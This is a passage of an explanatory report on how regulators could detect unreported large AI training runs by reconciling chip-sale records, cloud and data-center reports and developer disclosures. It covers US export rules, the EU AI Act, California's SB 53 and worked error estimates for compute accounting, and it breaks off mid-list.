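# Cross-checking chip sales, cloud reports and developer disclosures in AI oversight

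## Who in the AI supply chain can see a large training run?

Developers make a large AI model through a training run, a very long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs fit an enormous body of data. Training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. The chips reach the developer through a fairly short chain of companies that design them, make them, build them into servers, house them and rent them out. Each company keeps records for its own commercial reasons, and governments have begun to require some of them to disclose part of this information. This raises the question of whether an official could spot an undeclared large training run by comparing several sets of records.

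### Measuring a run

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, where each operation is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations a chip or group of chips performs each second. Chips never hold their peak speed through a whole run because they spend some of the time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve during the run.

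Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip still commonly used as a yardstick, has a peak of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision usual in training. If a developer runs 38,000 of them for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 34% utilization, the total is 38,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million × 0.34, or about 10²⁶ FLOP. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives around 60,000 H100s for a run of the same size, length and utilization. That figure implies a peak of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, well under the usual 16-bit rating. Converting between chip counts and training runs requires choosing a peak speed, and here the lower speed raises the number of chips needed by more than half.

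Most fleets mix several generations of chips, so analysts often count chips in H100-equivalents, where a chip 2.5 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5.

The developer can calculate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training data. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the standard rule of about six operations per parameter for each token of training data (a token is roughly a fragment of a word). By this rule, a model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data also needs about 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that knows only the chips and the hours can therefore, in principle, reach the same total as one that knows only the model and the data.

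A run counts as *unreported* if a rule required someone to declare it and no one did. A secret run below every threshold is undisclosed but not unreported, because no one had to declare it. If a cloud provider reports a run but the developer does not, the run is not unreported either, because the authorities know about it. The developer may still have broken the law.

### One batch of chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts Nvidia's share of the market for designing data-center graphics processors (GPUs) at over 90%. Nvidia's order book records the product, quantity, date and direct buyer. A few buyers make up much of the business. In fiscal 2026, one direct customer brought in 22% of the company's revenue and another brought in 14%, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data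 Center Sales* (2026).

That sounds convenient for an overseer, who would have few names to follow, but a direct customer is often a middleman. In NVIDIA's *Segment Information*, a note to the annual report for that year, the company counts distributors, server makers and system integrators as direct customers, alongside cloud companies and AI model makers. Beyond them it has to estimate. It attributes 76% of its data-center revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan to end customers in the United States and Europe, and it labels the number an estimate. (Its public breakdown by type of buyer is cruder still. NVIDIA announced in 2026 that it would divide data-center sales into two groups, one for public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies and one for AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. Its internal ledger is surely finer than that.)

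Nvidia has no chip factory, so a foundry makes the batch. That foundry is very likely TSMC of Taiwan, which held about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, according to Sastry and colleagues. A foundry counts the silicon wafers it processes, and the firms that package and test the chips count how many work. These counts set an upper limit on how many chips can exist. Production would be hard to hide, as Sastry and colleagues argue, because hardly anyone could build a second factory to make "ghost chips" close to the state of the art, and inspectors could compare a known factory's output with its purchases of materials. But the foundry sells to Nvidia, and the foundry's records don't cover what happens to the chips after they leave the factory.

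Next the batch goes to a server maker. Nvidia's *Business*, the opening part of its February 2026 annual report, describes the company's data-center products as complete racks, subsystems or modules, which it often brings to market through server makers, integrators and distributors. The unit of sale therefore changes along the way, and a module from Nvidia may reach the next buyer inside another company's rack. Makers keep the serial numbers of boards and servers for warranty and repair, and these can link the module to the rack as long as each firm records them and passes them on. A distributor knows who bought the rack and where it went, but not whether the buyer later resold it, unless the buyer tells the distributor.

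The owner of the data center where the rack ends up knows how much floor space and power each tenant has, and how much electricity each tenant's equipment draws from the grid. In colocation, where the tenant brings its own computers, the owner may know little else. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write that a facility's energy use could be converted into a reasonable approximation of its FLOP, but they warn that such coarse measurements may reveal only large-scale violations. Heim and colleagues note that power does not rise in simple proportion to the work a chip does. An electricity meter also cannot distinguish a training run from inference (the everyday running of a finished model for its users) if the two draw similar power.

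A cloud provider, which rents out the chips by the hour, knows a good deal more. Heim and colleagues list what providers already collect:

- the customer's name, billing address, payment details and internet addresses, much of which a determined customer could fake
- the hardware the customer asked for and the hours of use, which a customer would find difficult or impossible to alter
- power consumption and network traffic between machines, which a customer could disguise, probably at some cost in performance
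- in some cases, how busy each chip is

Multiplying chips by hours gives what Heim and colleagues call a compute budget, an upper limit on the size of any single job the customer ran on that equipment. The budget does not show whether the customer used it for one huge model or fifty small ones, but the pattern of network traffic can help to determine this. By design, the provider does not normally see the customer's code or data. It also cannot see what the customer does at a rival provider.

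The evidence for this list is decent but limited. Heim and colleagues drew on public privacy policies and six interviews with providers, the last in February 2024. Seferis and Fist give much the same list in 2026, but they take it from the earlier paper, so they don't independently confirm it.

Only the developer, the last company in the chain, knows directly how many parameters and how much data the run involved, how many times it restarted, and whether the work continued on a second cluster. Outsiders have no simple way to check any of this. Sastry and colleagues point out that even the chip doing the work receives only a stream of very low-level instructions.

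### Reports about oneself and reports about a customer

The developer knows the most about a training run and has the most reason to keep it quiet. Its reports give the regulator detail that has to be taken on trust, and Heim and colleagues caution that self-reports "may not always be reliable" as the incentives to obscure results grow. Cloud providers and chip sellers can report less detail, but they did not choose what the customer would do with the chips. They have their own interests too, and a cloud provider may be reluctant to report a customer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars with it.

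Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, what the government would learn about a training run depended on who had to report and about whom. The order required developers to report their own training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Owners of clusters with fast networking and a speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the clusters' existence and location. Cloud providers were to report customers' large training runs only if the customers were foreign.

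Suppose an American developer rented the 38,000 H100s in the example above from an American cloud provider and trained for slightly longer, so that the run passed 10²⁶ operations. Only the developer would have had to report the run. The cluster's peak speed, about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, was too low for its owner to have to report the cluster, and the cloud provider had no duty to report because the customer was not foreign. If a foreign company had rented the same chips for the same run, the duty would have fallen on the provider. Heim and colleagues recommended closing this gap by extending providers' customer checks to domestic developers of frontier models.

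Cross-checking is harder when the supplier and customer are the same company. Some leading AI firms run their own data centers, and others have exclusive partnerships with a cloud company. Heim and colleagues argue that a firm should not escape a provider's duties by describing its use as internal. Under that rule, the firm would still have to report as a provider, but its two reports would not be independent, because the same management would sign both.

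### Where the idea came from

Tim Hwang was among the first to write about computing power as a way to govern AI, in 2018. The argument took its current form in a February 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They argued that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that can be counted. Outsiders can detect large concentrations of chips, sellers can refuse to supply them, and only a few companies make them.

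They also saw that counting chips would not be enough. Most AI development took place on rented chips, so a regulator who knew the owner and location of every large cluster would still know little about its use. They therefore discussed two measures. The first was an international registry in which makers, sellers and resellers would record each transfer of an AI chip, ideally with an identifier built into the chip (they left open how to do that cheaply without damaging it). The second was for cloud providers and developers to report large-scale use. They disagreed about which of their proposals, if any, would be desirable, and warned that a regulator that pooled such reports would hold commercial and strategic secrets that spies would want.

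*Governing Through the Cloud*, published a month later, proposes four roles for cloud providers: they would secure the models on their machines, keep records, verify what customers claim and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules. The proposal draws on banking rules, which require banks to establish who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. Heim and colleagues presented it as a complement to rules on developers. They limited it to the few customers who can afford frontier-scale computing, partly because critics had called the US government's proposal to check *all* foreign cloud customers ineffective against cyber threats and bad for privacy and American competitiveness.

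### Protection or repetition?

From here people can reach two quite different conclusions about putting duties on several layers of the chain at once.

On one view, the layers together catch what any single layer would miss. Wasil and colleagues argue that, in general, no verification method is foolproof, but the strengths of one can cover the weaknesses of another. They would also add customs data and financial records. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, expect governments to want multiple layers of defense even if chips could one day report on their own use. The supply chain lends this view some support because its blind spots differ. Nvidia can know that a distributor bought 5,000 chips without knowing who uses them. A cloud provider can track a customer's usage to the second, but it may have no record of what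 that customer rents elsewhere.

The opposing view is that layered duties mostly make the same companies report the same things under different definitions. The supply chain has many stages but few companies, and some companies work at several stages. Google designs chips, owns data centers, rents out computing and trains frontier models. If one rule requires the speed of a cluster, another the number of operations in a training run and a third the identity of a customer, a company like Google may file three descriptions of one activity that officials can't easily combine. Heim and colleagues would answer that a provider's report can reduce the reporting burden, because one provider serves many developers and can screen out the small ones. This works only for developers who rent their computing.

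The disagreement depends largely on whether the reports are independent of each other and use comparable units. Reports that draw on the same source may well have the same gaps. For a developer that trains in its own data center, the closest outside records are the chip seller's invoice and the electricity bill, and neither can establish whether the developer used the chips to train a new model or to answer users' questions.

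## Which reports must each layer file today, and who receives them?

For almost fifteen months, the United States had a plan under Executive Order 14110 to gather reports from developers, cluster owners and cloud providers in the Department of Commerce. Developers had to disclose the size of a run, who held the model's parameters, how the parameters were protected from theft and how the model did in safety tests. An official could have compared a developer's declaration with the cluster owner's report and asked whether the cluster was big enough for the run.

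Commerce proposed two regulations in 2024 to turn the order into routine filings. The January proposal would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and certify their checking procedures to Commerce every year. Providers would also have had to report, within 15 days, any transaction with a foreign customer that could be used to train a large model with uses in cyberattacks. The September proposal would have required developers and cluster owners to notify Commerce every quarter of large training runs and clusters that were under way or planned for the next six months. Commerce had completed neither regulation when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

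The general customer check also had a legal basis in an executive order that Trump signed in January 2021, so it could have continued after Biden's order ended. The cloud rule that Commerce put into force in November 2026 is a separate measure based on export controls. It covers computing power for companies from particular countries and contains no general duty to identify the foreign customers of American clouds.

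### What foundries report

Since May 2025, the foundry due-diligence rule has required foundries to file quarterly reports on some AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, wrote the rule because foundries could not always tell what they were making. The export limits depend on a finished chip's performance. A customer can understate that performance, and its contract may forbid the foundry to examine the design file. A customer can also order a modest chip and have a packaging firm build it into something faster. BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of designs with more than 50 billion transistors and a certain kind of fast memory, but later found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the limits too.

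BIS therefore presumes that a logic chip made with an advanced production process is a restricted data-center chip, and the foundry needs a license to ship it anywhere in the world unless it can overcome that presumption. It can do so if the designer is on a list of *approved* companies that BIS has vetted, if an approved packaging firm attests to the number of transistors in the finished product, or if the designer is *authorized*. Authorized designers are companies from Taiwan or certain friendly countries, with no parent in China or another embargoed country, that have agreed to give the foundry information about themselves to pass on to BIS.

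A foundry's quarterly report covers the restricted chips it makes for authorized designers. It contains:

- the designer's name, address and contact person
- a completed vetting form, with questions such as whether a freight forwarder is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying
- the product names, the model numbers if the foundry knows them, and the quantity sold in the quarter

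The foundry must investigate any unresolved "yes" on the vetting form before it goes ahead. Reports are due about a month after the quarter ends, so the report for August to October 2026 was due on 30 November.

The quarterly reports give officials very little help in working out how many AI chips exist, because they cover only authorized designers, not approved ones. The original list of approved designers has 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. (One sentence in the rule's preamble refers to foundries reporting on approved designers too, but the reporting section does not require it, and a foundry can stop reporting on a designer once BIS approves it.) With Nvidia on the approved list, a foundry could file a complete and accurate report that omitted nearly every chip in a large AI cluster. BIS wanted to watch companies it had not yet vetted, and the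 reports may serve that purpose well.

The group of authorized designers is also meant to shrink. Under the January 2025 text, a designer that wants to have authorized status after 13 April 2026 must apply to become an approved designer, and its authorized status ends 180 days after it applies.

In November 2026, BIS tightened the rule as part of a larger package. Foundries and packaging firms now need a license to ship a restricted data-center chip to any destination if its designer is neither approved nor authorized. The National Law Review (2026) explains that BIS also removed two ways to overcome the presumption for designers in China and several other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) identifies Israel as a country the change will affect immediately, because its designers cannot qualify as authorized and must already have approval to avoid disruption. An unvetted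 designer's chips should now appear in a license application, where an overseer can find them, but the approved companies' chips still don't appear in either kind of filing.

### What exporters report

The November 2026 package also created a monthly report. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Suppliers are exempt if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but they must then report the shipment to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The first reports, covering the last twelve days of November, were due on 1 December 2026.

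According to the National Law Review, each report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product and its stock number, the quantity, the date, and the chip's total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the official speed rating in US export controls. Multiplying it by the quantity gives the shipment's computing capacity, so of the export filings described here, these reports come closest to a record of how much capacity each recipient got.

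BIS's record of chip sales and shipments is incomplete. If an American cloud company ships 10,000 chips to its own site in Malaysia, BIS gets a monthly report. If a Malaysian company buys the same chips, BIS should get a license application. But if a German company buys them for ordinary European customers, the new rule requires neither a report nor an application, and a sale between two American companies inside the United States is not an export. According to the foundry rule's preamble, BIS also monitors general trade data, which may fill some of the gap for shipments abroad but can't for domestic sales.

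Holland & Knight also describes a new license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. The rule's summary lists only the other five countries.

Chips for China come under separate rules. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved license applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) include a test of every shipment by an independent laboratory before it leaves the United States, and customer checks by the buyer to keep unauthorized users from accessing the chips remotely. The seller may also ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers for use in the United States. To show compliance with this cap, a seller presumably has to document its domestic sales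 of that product, which is more than the monthly reports require.

### What data centers and clouds report

The main duty on this layer is the remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026. Its target is a workaround. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them in a data center in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply such chips, or servers that contain them, when the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go to a data center that provides a large volume of computing power to restricted companies. (The text calls AI "Super Intelligence", in line with a recent executive order.)

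A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US government's list of arms-embargoed countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

A large volume means access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the ratings of all the chips in the group. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100s. Running for 90 days at 34% utilization, 750 H100s would perform roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and notes that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let companies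 export more than twice as much without a license.

Suppose a server maker wants to sell 5,000 H100s to a data center in Norway. It first has to ask what the data center knows about its own customers, including whether restricted companies own or control any of them, directly or indirectly. There are then three possibilities:

- The data center shows that its customers have no such links. The server maker can ship without a license. It must keep the evidence and tell the data center in writing that a later change of use may need authorization.
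- The data center shows that a Chinese company's subsidiary will rent 1,000 of the chips. This is over the threshold, so the server maker needs a license.
- The data center can't or won't answer. BIS then presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use, and the server maker has to resolve the doubt or get a license before it ships.

The third possibility makes the rule much more effective, because without the presumption a supplier would do best to ask no questions. The presumption may make it hard for a data center with poor records to buy chips, even though BIS has never dealt with the data center directly.

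The duty also applies after the chips are delivered. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 of them a year later, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the Norwegian operator needs the license, even if it had no part in the original export. BIS adds together the capacity of separate sites if they are "linked", meaning they share resources and workloads as one system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest.

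Holland & Knight explains that the rule also covers a data center whose customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that operators may have to rewrite their contracts to get this information. This part of the rule comes close to requiring operators to find out what the computing is used for, which ordinary cloud records seldom show.

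Data centers already serving restricted companies on this scale must have a license by 17 February 2027 to continue doing so. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that applying by that date is not enough, and that the provision does not define "significant volume of compute power".

The rule applies widely but produces little regular reporting. The exporter must "obtain and be able to provide" evidence of the data center's customer checks, so the evidence normally stays in the exporter's files until BIS asks for it. If everything is in order, as in the first case above, BIS may never hear of the Norwegian data center. This works for enforcement, where an official already suspects someone, but much less well for a routine search for undeclared runs, because an official can't compare records that nobody has sent.

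One exception requires a report on a cloud customer. A data center may exceed the threshold without a license if the restricted company uses the computing only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), anyone relying on this exception must send BIS the restricted company's name, the aggregate TPP and a description of the checks performed. Roughly the same report would be useful for training runs, but the exception excludes any system that generates text, images, software or other new content. Katten also found an inconsistency. Under the preamble, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a license, which would leave the exception with little effect.

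The remote-access rule has a weaker legal basis than an ordinary chip control. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network fell outside the export regulations. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over remote access. The bill has not become law. BIS can answer that its rule controls the chips and what their owners do with them, and it describes the new control as an extension of existing ones. A court might accept this argument for the initial export but doubt it for a Norwegian operator that merely signs a new customer. BIS is taking comments until January 2027 and may revise the rule.

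The rule does not apply when an American developer rents chips in Virginia from an American provider. Nothing leaves the country, so neither company has to file anything with BIS under it.

Other governments may add their own reporting requirements. Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centers there will have to disclose chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

### What developers report

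The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a declaration of a training run. It presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its "systemic risk" class once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. For a carefully planned run, that may be well before training ends. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026.

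Developers must also keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The documentation includes the number of operations, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. An official could check all three figures against a data center's records, so the documentation is a more promising source than the notification. But the Act applies to models that a developer places on the EU market. A company that trains a model in the United States for its own use and releases nothing in Europe may have nothing to notify.

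California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. As enacted, it requires them to publish a report when they release a new model and to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

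SB 53's computation threshold determines which developers the law covers. The law does not require them to announce that a training run has begun or report how many operations it took. A summary of internal risks might reveal an unreleased model to the state, but it would not give officials an operation count to compare with a cloud provider's records.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's model fairly closely, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates a new office in the Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. Its safety duties begin on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which could in principle check a developer's records rather than rely on its own statements.

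In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so overriding these laws takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

### Where the reports end up

None of these rules sends all three kinds of data to one recipient. BIS receives the chip filings and any reports about data centers, but the duties that replaced Executive Order 14110 do not require developers to report to it. The Commission receives notifications from developers but not the matching records from American chip sellers. California's emergency office and New York's financial regulator will each receive part of what developers know. Officials may be able to exchange some of this material, but the filing duties do not create a shared record.

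Outsiders can't do the comparison for them. US export-control law generally keeps information from license applications and other authorizations confidential, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides releasing it is in the national interest. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, but the notifications behind it are not public. The documents developers must publish mainly cover safety practices and released models.

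The table sets out the main duties as of December 2026, with the state laws as enacted.

| Who reports | What | Trigger | How often | To whom | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundries | Designer's identity, vetting form, chip models and quantities | Restricted data-center chips made for an authorized designer | Quarterly | BIS | Generally no |
| Foundries and packaging firms | License application | Restricted data-center chips from a designer neither approved nor authorized | Before shipping | BIS | Generally no |
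| Exporters | Parties and parents, destination, product, TPP, quantity, date | Shipment to a US-headquartered recipient in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Monthly | BIS | Generally no |
| Exporters | License application | Other shipments of advanced chips to those five countries | Before shipping | BIS | Generally no |
| Exporters and data-center operators | License application | Knowledge that a data center will provide over 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies | Before shipping or changing the use; by 17 February 2027 for existing services | BIS | Generally no |
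| Exporters | Evidence of a data center's customer checks | Supply of advanced chips to a foreign data center | Kept on file | BIS, on request | No |
| Users of the recommender-system exception | Customer, aggregate TPP, checks performed | Reliance on the exception | When relying on it | BIS | Generally no |
| Developers under the EU AI Act | Notification of a systemic-risk model | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | Once per model, within two weeks | European Commission | List of models only |
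| Developers under the EU AI Act | Operations, training time, energy use | Request from the AI Office | On request | AI Office | No |
| Developers under California's SB 53 | Report on a new model | Release of a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | At each release | Developer's own website | Yes |
| Developers under California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | An incident | Within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | No |
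| Developers under SB 53 with revenue above $500 million | Summaries of risk from internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk | Normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| Developers under New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | An incident, from 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Generally no |

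## How is one layer's report checked against another's?

If one official received the reports from chip sellers, data centers and developers, that official could reconcile them, roughly as an accountant reconciles a company's books with its bank statements. Reconciling means comparing two records of the same thing, listing the differences and looking for an explanation of each one. The official would do this twice, once for the chips themselves and once for the work they did.

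### Counting the chips

Chips sold = chips installed + chips in stock or in transit + chips retired + chips unaccounted for

Suppose a seller's records show that it delivered 500,000 H100s over two years. Data centers report 430,000 installed, distributors and shippers are holding 40,000, and owners have scrapped 15,000. The remaining 15,000 are unaccounted for.

The 15,000 missing H100s are only 3% of the chips sold, but at 40% utilization they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over six months. The gap may also have an ordinary explanation. A seller may book a sale when the chips leave its warehouse, while the data center reports them only once they are running. One firm may count modules while another counts racks. Someone may discard a dead board without reporting it. The official has to rule out causes like these before treating the missing chips as evidence of anything.

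In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that inspectors track random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction, confirming each chip's owner and location. If 3% of the 500,000 chips are missing, a random sample of 100 serial numbers has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The inspectors would have to draw the sample from the seller's list, because a data center's list contains only the chips it admits to having. Baker and colleagues would consider exempting people who own only a few chips. They also concede that chips already in use would be a challenge, since inspectors would have to work out their owners and locations after the fact.

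An official could instead look for secret data centers, for example with satellite images. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would do both but expect tracking chips to be more reliable, because the chip supply chain is narrow and a hidden data center may be hard to find. They also worry that developers will get better at spreading one training run over many sites. An inspector might ignore a site with 5,000 chips as too small to matter and miss a large run that uses several such sites.

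### Accounting for the work

Chips × peak speed × utilization × time = declared training + declared other use + idle time + residual

The left side is the work a cluster could have done at its normal working speed over the whole period. Idle time is on the right because some of that capacity is lost when chips are switched off, under repair or waiting for a job. "Other use" includes inference and experiments. The residual is whatever is left, and it would include any unreported training run on a known cluster.

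A developer trying to stay under a threshold normally has a reason to report too little training. But when an official balances the account in this way, reporting too little training makes the residual bigger, so a dishonest developer would do better to exaggerate something harmless. For example, it could claim that its chips spent a month answering users' questions when they were training a model. The official therefore has to check the harmless entries about as carefully as the training runs.

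### Two estimates of one run

An official can estimate the size of a declared training run from the hardware, or from the model by counting six operations per parameter for each token. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the figure of six in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research center. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

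The rule works best for *dense* models, which use every parameter to process every token. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues would count only those. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, an official who puts the full trillion into the formula will get an answer ten times too high.

The rule also omits some of the extra computation that long texts require, but this often makes little difference. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple rule and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%.

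The two estimates are most useful to an official when they come from different companies. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,384 H100s. At 40% utilization, that many chips would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer declared a run of this size and its cloud provider reported that the chips were in use for 67 days, the two reports would be consistent. If the provider reported 150 days instead, both reports could be true only if utilization was about 18%. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, so the official would have good reason to ask what else the chips were doing.

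Comparing two estimates from the same developer is much less useful. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for both and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. In earlier research they cite, the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. Gaps between twofold and tenfold are therefore hard to interpret. A dishonest developer can also pass the check by choosing four or five false numbers that agree with each other, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of comparison won't detect fraud.

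(They mention one estimate that doesn't depend on anyone's records. Models trained with more computation tend to do better on tests, so an official could test a released model and work backwards to the computation behind it. But training methods keep improving, so a good score may reflect a better method rather than a bigger run, and the official can't test a model that nobody has released.)

### What the European Commission accepts

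The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out two weeks before the EU's duties for these models took effect. An annex describes both methods and lets developers use either one, or another method. The estimate must be, in the developer's best judgment, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission allows this much error partly because developers may have to estimate before training is finished. Developers must also record their assumptions and uncertainties.

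The annex gives estimates for eight small models, two by the hardware method and six by the model-based method. In one hardware example, a model took 370,000 hours of H100 time. At a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 50% utilization, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission doesn't apply both methods to any of the eight, so the annex doesn't show how closely the methods agree in practice.

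A 30% margin is reasonable for a developer working out whether it must notify the Commission, but rather loose for reconciling one report with another. Two honest estimates of the same run can differ by a factor of almost 1.9 and still both be within the margin, because one can be 23% too low and the other 43% too high. Near the threshold, a reported figure of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could describe a run of 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the limit. For a declared run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the margin is 6 × 10²⁵, six times the size of a run at the EU threshold.

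The Commission also lets developers leave out some kinds of work, such as safety tests and failed experiments whose results they throw away. This work still uses chips, so it has to appear under "other use", or even an honest developer will have a residual.

### How large a run could hide in the errors?

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and runs at 40% utilization for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Its total capacity is:

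100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The official doesn't know any of these numbers exactly. Let's say that the chip count has a standard error of 10%, utilization 25% and time 5%. (A standard error is the typical size of a mistake. If mistakes follow the usual bell curve, about two thirds of them are smaller than this.) If the three errors are independent, they will sometimes cancel out, so simply adding them would overstate the total. The right method is to square each error, add the squares and take the square root:

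√(0.10² + 0.25² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.27

The estimate of the cluster's capacity is therefore uncertain by about 27%, or 0.95 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Suppose the developer used the cluster for an unreported run of 10²⁶ FLOP. That is ten times the EU threshold but only about one standard error. If the official investigates every cluster whose unexplained residual exceeds one standard error, about one honest cluster in six will face an investigation. Raising the cutoff to two standard errors reduces that to about one in 44, but the official will then catch this run only about one time in six. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is about a tenth of a standard error, which is too small to detect.

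Better records would help, but some would help far more than others:

| Improvement in the records | Combined error | Error in FLOP | Size of a 10²⁶ run, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 0.95 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 |
| Exact running time | 27% | 0.93 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 |
| Exact chip count | 25% | 0.88 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 |
| Utilization error cut from 25% to 12.5% | 17% | 0.58 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 |
| Exact utilization | 11% | 0.39 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 |
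| Utilization error cut to 5% and chip count error to 2% | 7% | 0.25 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 |

A perfect chip count makes almost no difference on its own, because utilization accounts for more than 80% of the squared error. Export reports alone are therefore little help in finding hidden runs. They can improve the chip count, but they contain nothing about utilization, which the developer knows best. Once the official has a good figure for utilization, the chip count becomes the largest remaining source of error, and the sellers' records become much more useful.

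Even the best records in the table wouldn't reveal a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The combined error would have to be below 1% for a run of that size to equal three standard errors.

The example simplifies the official's task in at least two ways. It assumes that the developer's declared uses are exactly right, although the Commission would accept an error of 30% in a declared run. It also assumes that the official knows which peak speed to use. Erben and colleagues point out that chips can run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so if the official assumes 16-bit training and the developer used 8-bit numbers at the same utilization, the capacity estimate will be about half what it should be.

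Checking clusters one at a time also helps, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on one cluster is harder to find in the total than in that cluster's own account. If ten clusters like this one have independent errors, the error in their combined capacity is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the official has made the same mistake about utilization at all ten, the combined error could be close to three times that.

### Compute accounting

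Baker and colleagues have worked out this kind of check in the most detail. They call it compute accounting, and they would use it to show that declared work adds up to nearly all the work that known chips did. They were considering how rival countries such as the United States and China could verify an agreement on AI, which is a harder problem than a regulator checking companies at home. Their RAND working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and it had not been formally peer reviewed when they released it.

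They divide the problem into four subgoals, which amount to four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as the developer described it?
- Does the declared work have the properties that the rules require? For example, did the model pass a safety test?
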